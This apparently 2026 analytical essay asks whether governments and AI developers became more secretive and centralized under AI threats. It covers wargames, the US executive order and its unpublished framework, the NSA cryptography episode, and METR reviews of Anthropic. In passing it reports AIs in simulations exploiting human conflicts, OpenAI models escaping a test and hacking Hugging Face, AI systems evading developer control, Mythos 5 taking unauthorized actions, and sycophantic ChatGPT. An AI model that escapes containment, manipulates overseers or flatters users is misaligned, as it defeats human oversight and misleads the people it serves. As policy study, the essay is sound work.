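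In the simulation, one person represented the whole AI safety community, which guaranteed that its views could reach the President. In reality, its members disagree with each other, and officials can ignore all of them.

The organizers' choice of characters can also determine the result. In one exercise, the US government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development, and humanity won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, but it had too little computing power and influence to get a similar agreement, and the AIs won. The two games suggest that it matters which country's leaders are worried, but they can't show how worried real leaders would be.

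The second game also raised a problem for leaders who hope AI advisers will keep them informed. Once the AI became persuasive enough, every important player needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals. The person playing the AI may have overestimated how persuasive real systems would be.

### What officials recommended in a calmer setting

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. They received a background paper beforehand and considered five futures for 2030. In the mildest, AI progress had stalled. In others, rival powers each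 had a superintelligence they could control, one power had the only superintelligence, or nobody could control superintelligence.

Participants recommended safeguards against control by a small faction, such as a chief executive and close allies, or a political or military leader. They also called for international cooperation, including between rivals. With a day to think, these officials and experts wanted to spread power. The organizers could test whether fear would change such views by asking a similar group the same questions during a simulated emergency.

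### Why these games can't settle the question

These exercises would not show whether a leader would normally respond to danger by meeting with fewer people, because the organizers usually decide who takes part. A player in a RAND exercise cannot dismiss half the committee or call a trusted friend instead of the Treasury Secretary. The facilitator also draws responses from the group, which makes it harder for one person to dominate.

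The players also weren't typical of the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency groups, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only seven were current or former government principals. In one group, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. A junior analyst playing a cabinet secretary doesn't have the secretary's reputation or department to protect.

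The 26 deaths were fictional, and everyone could leave after two hours. The second turn was more frightening than the first, but it also gave players new facts, such as who had carried out the attack, so any change in their behavior could have come from the fear or the new information. RAND did not test a similar group on the same technical problem without the danger.

The published findings mainly record what players discussed. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), for instance, draws on 26 games about economic disruption to identify the issues, capabilities and plans that players considered necessary. Such a list can't show whose opinion prevailed. The Canadian workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The rule encourages candor but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a senior official overruled everyone else.

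### An experiment that could test the predictions

Organizers could fix most of these problems by varying one condition at a time. To test threat-rigidity, they would vary the level of danger and the time available. Smith and colleagues already plan to rerun their scenario with new capabilities and more developed plans, and CSIS wants games that vary the warning time and how much companies cooperate.

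Each session would have one leader with the authority to decide, four close aides, and 20 advisers waiting in other rooms. The advisers would include scientists, lawyers, foreign officials and a company's safety staff, each with some useful information. The leader could contact any number of them, or none. In the high-threat version, an AI has killed people and more attacks seem likely. In the low-threat version, the same fault has appeared in an isolated test network. The evidence and the best technical response would be the same in both versions. Half the leaders in each version would get 30 minutes and the other half two hours.

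Before the main simulation, every group would practice an easier crisis in which disconnecting a data center solved the problem. In the main simulation, disconnecting would work in half the sessions and make things worse in the rest, and a careful group could find clues about which case it faced. A well-prepared leader would disconnect the data center only in the sessions where doing so would help.

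| Prediction | What the organizers would record | Result that would support threat-rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower counsel | How many advisers the leader contacts, and whose first choice becomes the decision | Under high threat, leaders contact fewer advisers and follow their own first choice more often. |
| Less information | Which documents the leader opens, how many options the group considers, and whether it notices a planted warning | Under high threat, groups read less, consider fewer options and miss more warnings. |
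| Familiar playbooks | Whether the group disconnects the data center when the clues point against it | Under high threat, more groups do so. |

Everyone would privately write down their preferred option before and after the discussion. The organizers could then see who had persuaded whom, which they can't learn from a list of topics.

Simulations could also separate fear from reasonable secrecy. Each adviser might have a known chance of leaking, and a leak would penalize the team. The organizers could then calculate the best number of advisers to consult. Leaders who consulted about that many would be acting prudently, but if leaders under high threat consulted far fewer, that would support the theory.

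A handful of sessions would not be enough to show whether leaders consult fewer advisers under high threat. The organizers need roughly 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² sessions at each threat level to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* advisers at the usual 5% significance level, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much leaders typically vary. If *s* is four advisers and high threat makes leaders consult two fewer, the organizers need 16 × (4 ÷ 2)² = 64 sessions at each level, or 128 in all. With only four sessions, two at each level, the difference would have to be at least 11 advisers for the same chance of detection.

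The same 128 sessions could test whether blame reverses the effect. A foreign attacker would cause the fault in half of them, and the leader's own earlier decision would cause it in the other half. If leaders consulted two fewer advisers when threatened from outside but two more when they were to blame, the experiment would probably detect the reversal. If blame only canceled the effect, detecting that would take about 512 sessions.

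RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, so finding leaders would be harder than running enough sessions. Staff could play the advisers repeatedly, but each leader could take part only once, because the second time they would know about the planted warning. The organizers would need at least 128 people who have made large decisions in governments or companies. To make the threat feel more real, a panel of former senior officials could score each leader's performance, since people at that level usually care about their reputation among their peers.

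## Whether governments have closed up as AI has sped up

Unlike players in a simulation, a real government can choose who attends its meetings. In 2026 the Trump administration had to decide what to do about AI models that could find and exploit software flaws. Officials were alarmed, but the situation was milder than a fast takeoff because they had weeks or months to make most decisions. They moved control of AI testing toward the White House and the intelligence agencies, and told the public less. There is much less evidence that they took in less information themselves, and they dropped their original policy.

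### The turn in May

President Trump began his second term by rescinding President Biden's AI order, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that countries would not win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". By early May 2026 the White House was preparing to vet powerful models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Anthropic's Mythos had set off the first panic with its ability to find security flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since matched that ability.

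On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department had also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials shared their plans with executives from three leading companies and considered forming a working group of executives and officials to design the reviews.

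This reversal is the best evidence against the prediction about familiar playbooks. The administration had usually responded to AI by removing rules, and a rigid leadership would have removed more of them. The administration also reconsidered its dispute with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it, but by May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use its new models anyway.

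A defender of threat-rigidity theory could reply that the administration replaced one familiar approach with another, since governments have often handed dangerous technology to their security agencies. That reply is somewhat persuasive, because the security agencies gained the most from what followed.

### What the June order requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. In May he had declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He may have shortened the period because AI advances so much during a longer wait. At the doubling rate that Pistillo and colleagues report, AI capabilities grow by 68% in 90 days but only 19% in 30, so a calm leader could have made the same cut.

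*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are in cybersecurity. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to these models and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive them next. The government's access can begin up to 30 days before a model's release to the trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Press accounts often count the 30 days back from public release instead.

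The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work and must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, while CISA defends civilian networks. The NSA's director alone decides where the threshold lies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. That list does not include the Commerce Department, which had just signed the testing agreements.

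Control therefore moved to fewer people, but it moved across government as much as toward the top. Trump had an agency head with relevant expertise set the threshold, which is ordinary delegation for a technical decision. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. The crisis-centralization thesis would predict that the president or a few close aides would set the threshold themselves.

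The order fits the prediction about information better, because the test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen or deceive its developers might never reach the threshold. A company that kept a model for internal use would have no release date to trigger the 30 days of access, a loophole the America First Policy Institute warned about. People under threat tend to focus on the most prominent danger, which in the spring of 2026 was hacking. But the order was a cybersecurity measure from the start, and it left other agencies free to look for other dangers.

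Some of its provisions required the federal government to share information and tools with outside organizations. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws. The Department of Homeland Security had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

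Officials also imposed export controls in June that effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The US had used export controls for years to restrict sales of AI chips, so this response was familiar. But it was not very rigid, because officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security and let them return.

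### A framework that outsiders could not read

The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. Officials previewed it to selected companies on August 4. The White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The order does not require publication. American allies did not know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

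Forlini's sources say that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the talks. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be true if officials included a few small companies but left out most of them.

Democrats, Republicans and people outside both parties criticized the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, also criticized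 the secrecy. Other lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

In September a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies and left everyone else to work without knowing what the framework said. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it on September 10. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much the industry had influenced it. By then 66 days had passed since the deadline, which was longer than the agencies had been given to write the framework.

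The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, held open workshops and invited public comment on drafts of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, issued in 2023. The 2026 process drew on a much narrower range of advice. Some of the difference was justified, because the earlier framework gave general advice on managing risk and did not deal with unreleased models that could break into computers.

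The administration also remained open to some outside advice. It talked to many companies, and the senators worried that it had listened to them too much. Independent scientists, small developers and most of Congress had less chance to comment. An administration can have close ties to industry without being under any threat, so its choice of advisers is little evidence of fear.

Trump ordered the classified test in early June, before two OpenAI models escaped a closed test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, but the attack could not have prompted an order given the month before. If a threat did make officials more secretive, it was more likely Mythos.

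Secrecy about the rules could still deprive leaders of useful information. Outside experts can't point out a loophole in a document they haven't read. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would get a model into trouble. Even some of the people in the industry who were allowed to see the framework felt that the meeting had given them little guidance.

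### The testing center moves toward the White House

The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models changed more than the framework did. In 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year.

In June officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The center was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). By then the original reason for the pause had weakened, because the deadline for the framework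 had passed three months earlier.

This is the clearest change from earlier behavior in the American case, because the same office published its reviews before June and stopped afterward. The change affected what the public learned, but the center's staff could still pass their results to officials, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they stopped doing so.

Control of the center also moved to more senior officials. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute became acting director. According to a report in The Information, summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials around April to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,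 and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

By October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

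These changes match the prediction of constricted control better than anything in the order does. The order individually names three posts for the NSA director to consult on the threshold, and Kratsios and Cairncross hold two of them. If the center's leaders also report to them, the NSA director will hear from fewer people who are independent of each other. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

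The move could improve or worsen the information that officials get. Testers who work near the president's advisers can warn them sooner, and supporters of the move thought it might bring the center more prominence and money. But testers whose bosses have already chosen a policy may soften bad news. Outsiders could once compare the center's published findings with officials' claims, but publication ended just as that check became more useful.

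Rivalry between agencies may explain the move just as well as fear does. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. In the crises that 't Hart and colleagues studied, danger sometimes led agencies to compete for control. The repeated changes of director look more like that kind of competition than like officials uniting behind a leader.

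Other decisions in the autumn gave power away or sought more advice. In September, after more reports of AI systems evading their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration did not say how it would monitor the companies. He also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. A leader closed to advice would be unlikely to request one, although it matters more whether he reads it and whether the advisers feel free to disagree with him.

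### The request to stop breaking codes

The most secretive episode, which was kept quiet for months, concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the testing center that their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics that could break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei.

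On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, 2026). But the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

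Two people told Reuters that the NSA was also considering restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work might need security clearances. The restrictions would also give the agency a first look at significant findings and require companies to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption.

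Anthropic and OpenAI replied to some of this on December 5, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but did not mention a pause. They also defended testing their models this way, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

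A small team with security clearances would fit the prediction that advice would come from a narrower group. It would exclude many of the people best able to find mistakes, including some of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. The effect on information is less obvious, because the first look would leave the NSA better informed than it is now, while a complete halt would keep everyone, including the NSA, from learning how close the danger was.

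The proposals also resemble a voluntary scheme the agency ran in the early 1980s, in which academic cryptographers sent it their papers before publication. Reusing that approach would count as rigidity only if officials did so without asking what had changed, and there is no evidence of whether they asked. Much has changed since then. The earlier scheme dealt with papers by a small community of academics, while several companies in more than one country now have AI models that can do advanced mathematics.

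The public side of the government's response was more open. On December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers, and published specific guidelines. Officials had prepared for quantum computers, not AI mathematicians, but they had good reason to reuse the same remedy. It appears to work because the new standards rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own transitions up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

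Officials' public statements also differed. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Still, officials under strong pressure to agree would probably have settled on one message.

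### Goldwasser's case against slowing down

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says researchers who find a weakness in a working system should disclose it carefully, giving defenders time to assess and fix it. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone less sure which ciphers are safe. She adds that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

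Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited the argument in their statement, also have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. But *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that independent experts, as well as large companies, also said controls on research would hurt national security.

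Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Goldwasser's argument does not fully resolve this concern. A rival may eventually make the same discovery alone, but stealing the research would let it skip the work, and it could not steal research that nobody had done. The dispute therefore depends on whether rivals would make the discovery independently before defenders finished changing their systems.

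A rough calculation suggests that defenders have little time to spare. If China's lag of three to eight months also applied to cryptography, a Chinese lab could match the December findings between March and August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems by the end of June, and many other organizations will take longer. A pause could keep stolen results from shortening the time defenders have but would not extend it, while more research might show them which systems to fix first. The NSA may know of thefts that would change this assessment, but could not easily publish the evidence.

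### Other reasons for the secrecy

At least three explanations other than threat-rigidity could account for what the administration hid. One is that governments routinely keep methods of attack secret, and there is a strong general case for doing so. This explains the classified test well, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an enemy could learn what the government was worried about. It does not explain why the administration hid how the program chooses trusted partners or protects companies' trade secrets.

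Another possibility is that officials had little to publish. Semafor's columnist thought the government was not "hiding the ball" because "there isn't a ball to hide yet", and compared AI testing to air safety in the 1920s. Forlini called the document shown on August 4 a draft, and officials said it was still evolving. This explanation was weaker by October, after several outlets had described the framework as finished. Agencies also often publish drafts to improve them.

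The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies more room to withhold drafts than final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested a copy of the framework under the act, arguing that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". An administration that wanted to keep the framework private would therefore have a reason to keep calling it unfinished.

Party politics may also have contributed to the secrecy. The June order opens by praising the administration for removing its predecessor's rules, then sets up a system for reviewing new models. Publishing the details would have drawn attention to this reversal shortly before the midterm elections. VandeHei found that the NSA scrutinized unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several, but he could not fully explain why it kept this quiet.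 The order does not authorize any mandatory approval of new models, so rejecting them would be hard to reconcile with it. The companies may have agreed to hold the models back, or officials may have relied on other powers, such as the export controls they had used in June.

| What happened | Protecting attack methods | Unfinished document | Party politics | Threat-rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
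| Classified cyber test | Explains it well | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Possible |
| Framework unpublished in August | Explains the technical parts | Explains it well | Possible | Possible |
| Framework unpublished in October | Explains the technical parts | Weak | Possible | Possible |
| Testing center stops publishing | Explains cyber results only | Explains the first two months | Possible | Possible |
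| Testing staff report to the White House | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Possible | Good fit |
| Reported pause in cryptography research | Explains it well | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Good fit |

Threat-rigidity is at least possible in every row, but this is weak evidence for it because governments keep secrets for many reasons. Suppose a rigid administration would withhold such a framework 90% of the time and a calm one 60% of the time (both numbers are invented). Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after learning that the framework was withheld, put the chance of rigidity at only 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). Proof that senior officials had refused to hear a warning, or had never considered an alternative, would be much stronger evidence because calm leaders do those things less often, but no public account of 2026 contains such proof.

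### Britain as a comparison

Comparing the US with another government that faced the same models could help separate the effect of the threat from the effect of American politics. Britain is a natural choice because it has its own AI Security Institute and shares intelligence with the US through the Five Eyes alliance.

In June 2026 the alliance publicly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be close, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. It urged company boards to make sure their defenses would work under pressure. Britain therefore shared the alarm and said so publicly. So did the US, in the same month that it ordered a classified test and told its testing center to stop publishing.

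Britain also spends more on testing. The American center's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. That money could give ministers better information, but neither the budget nor the warning shows how they make decisions. A proper comparison is not yet possible without knowing who advised ministers before and after Mythos, whether decisions moved to the prime minister's office, and whether the institute kept publishing at the same rate. Evidence that both governments closed up at about the same time would strengthen the case for threat-rigidity, while American politics would become a better explanation for Washington's secrecy if Britain stayed open despite facing the same models.

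## Whether AI developers have closed up under pressure

Companies keep secrets whether or not they are under threat, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that its leaders feel threatened. Stronger evidence would be a company becoming more closed after a threat appeared, particularly if it shut out people who could have kept its secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest developers to test this way, because journalists, lawyers and outside reviewers have seen inside both. Their leaders have not faced a fast takeoff, but they have faced a staff revolt, a rival's strong new product and models that broke into other organizations' computers.

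### The board crisis at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their public statement said little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before because they wanted her to take over. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

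By Sunday night the directors had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had removed him.

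The directors' conduct fits the predictions that decision-makers under pressure consult fewer people and use less information. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development.

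But calm directors might have kept the same secret. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. They also tried something very unfamiliar during the crisis, asking Anthropic about a merger.

The staff revolt could fit either the model's closing condition or its loosening condition, depending on whether the directors counted as part of the group. If they did, employees were blaming their own leaders, and the model correctly predicts open dissent and a weaker board. If employees saw the directors as outsiders, they faced an external threat that they could beat, and the model correctly predicts that they would rally around Altman. Because the model can explain the revolt in these two opposite ways, the revolt gives it little support. A fair test would have required asking employees, before the letter began to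 circulate, whom they blamed.

The employees won because OpenAI could not build its models without them. A company whose AI did most of the research would have less to fear from such a letter.

### A "code red" over Google

In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personalized daily briefing called Pulse. Altman also encouraged people to change teams temporarily, and those responsible for improving ChatGPT held a daily call.

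Google was an outside threat that OpenAI could expect to beat, so the model predicts that OpenAI would fall back on what it knew best. It did, but improving its chatbot was a reasonable response because competition between chatbots is a gradual kind of change. Google's managers had reacted in much the same way when ChatGPT appeared three years earlier, and had also declared a code red.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks of the memo, but most of the work on that model must have come earlier, so the release does not show that the code red succeeded. OpenAI quickly returned to one of its postponed projects, announcing in January that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. A rigid company would have found it harder to change course again.

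One part of the plan looks less sensible. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman wanted to make better use of "user signals", or feedback from ChatGPT users. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and had concluded that a new training signal based on user feedback contributed to the problem. The public does not know what OpenAI's leaders discussed, but relying on such feedback again would be rigid if they had ignored that lesson and reasonable if they had added tests for flattery.

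### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to fix such flaws before other developers built models that could find them.

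Anthropic made this decision itself and discussed the model's abilities with US officials. No law required the restriction, and the company said its own safety policy didn't either. Outsiders don't know how many people inside Anthropic took part in the decision or whether anyone argued for a wider release.

Under the restricted release, most people could not use the model, but Anthropic published a long account of the model's abilities and its misbehavior in tests. The inner circle Kokotajlo describes would have kept that information to itself. Anthropic also gave access to Google, a direct competitor, which would be unexpected under either commercial secrecy or threat-rigidity.

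Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anthropic had stronger evidence when it withheld Mythos in 2026, because the model had already found real flaws. It changed its approach as it developed safeguards against cyber misuse, and by the summer it had general-release models that included them, such as Fable 5.

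### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best record of what a developer shows outsiders as its AI progress speeds up. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had published in August with some material removed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

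Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

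METR saw far more for its November assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz quotes METR as describing "unprecedented access", which covered measurements of the training process, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

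The redactions matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue, because they remove the evidence on bottlenecks. Readers can still examine the benchmark scores behind the estimate of past progress. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question, but other scientists could have suggested interpretations that neither METR nor Anthropic had considered.

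*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which also differed in how certain they sounded. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speed-up just below twofold and said this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold. Using data in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

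That difference mattered because METR was assessing whether Anthropic's models had reached an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed that threshold. Anthropic's leaders had the doubts in writing, so only the public lost information.

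The redactions soon led to a dispute with a committee of the British Parliament. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full assessment on November 27, and Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote for the company that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

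Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in private. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR. It could answer that politicians and their staff are more likely to leak than a nonprofit that depends on companies' trust, but it did not do so in its first letter.

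### Has Anthropic become more closed?

Earlier reviews provide a rough baseline. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) again received nonpublic evidence for a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with listed exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

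The closest comparison with November is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, because it concerned the same kind of risk. METR also relied heavily on nonpublic evidence in May, but had no specific redactions to report. By November, Anthropic was withholding most of the best evidence. The share of evidence available to the public had therefore fallen as the research accelerated. This pattern would fit threat-rigidity theory if the theory were about what companies publish.

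The public can learn more even if METR publishes a smaller share of the evidence it sees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR saw 10 important pieces of evidence in May and published all of them, then saw 40 in November and published 15. Anthropic would have withheld 63% of the evidence in November, up from none in May, but the public would have learned five more things. Anthropic might also have refused to give METR such deep access if it could not redact the results.

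Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence against rigidity. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its internal data, whereas leaders who had stopped listening would have chosen a friendlier reviewer.

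The one exception during those eleven weeks was METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. It would have tested a central prediction of the theory, that threatened organizations cut whatever does not serve their main goal. A company can have good commercial reasons to hide how it uses its computing power, but METR had already agreed to keep such information confidential.

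METR isn't fully independent either. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models and acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticized redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic's relations with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) fit the theory better. On August 4, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during its tests. Five weeks later, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The timing is consistent with Anthropic avoiding a critic, but it doesn't establish a motive. That same month, Anthropic let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

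The break with the institute was only partial. In October Anthropic published its own study of the Mythos 5 incident alongside an independent report. In December a British minister told Parliament that the institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and still tested the most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026).

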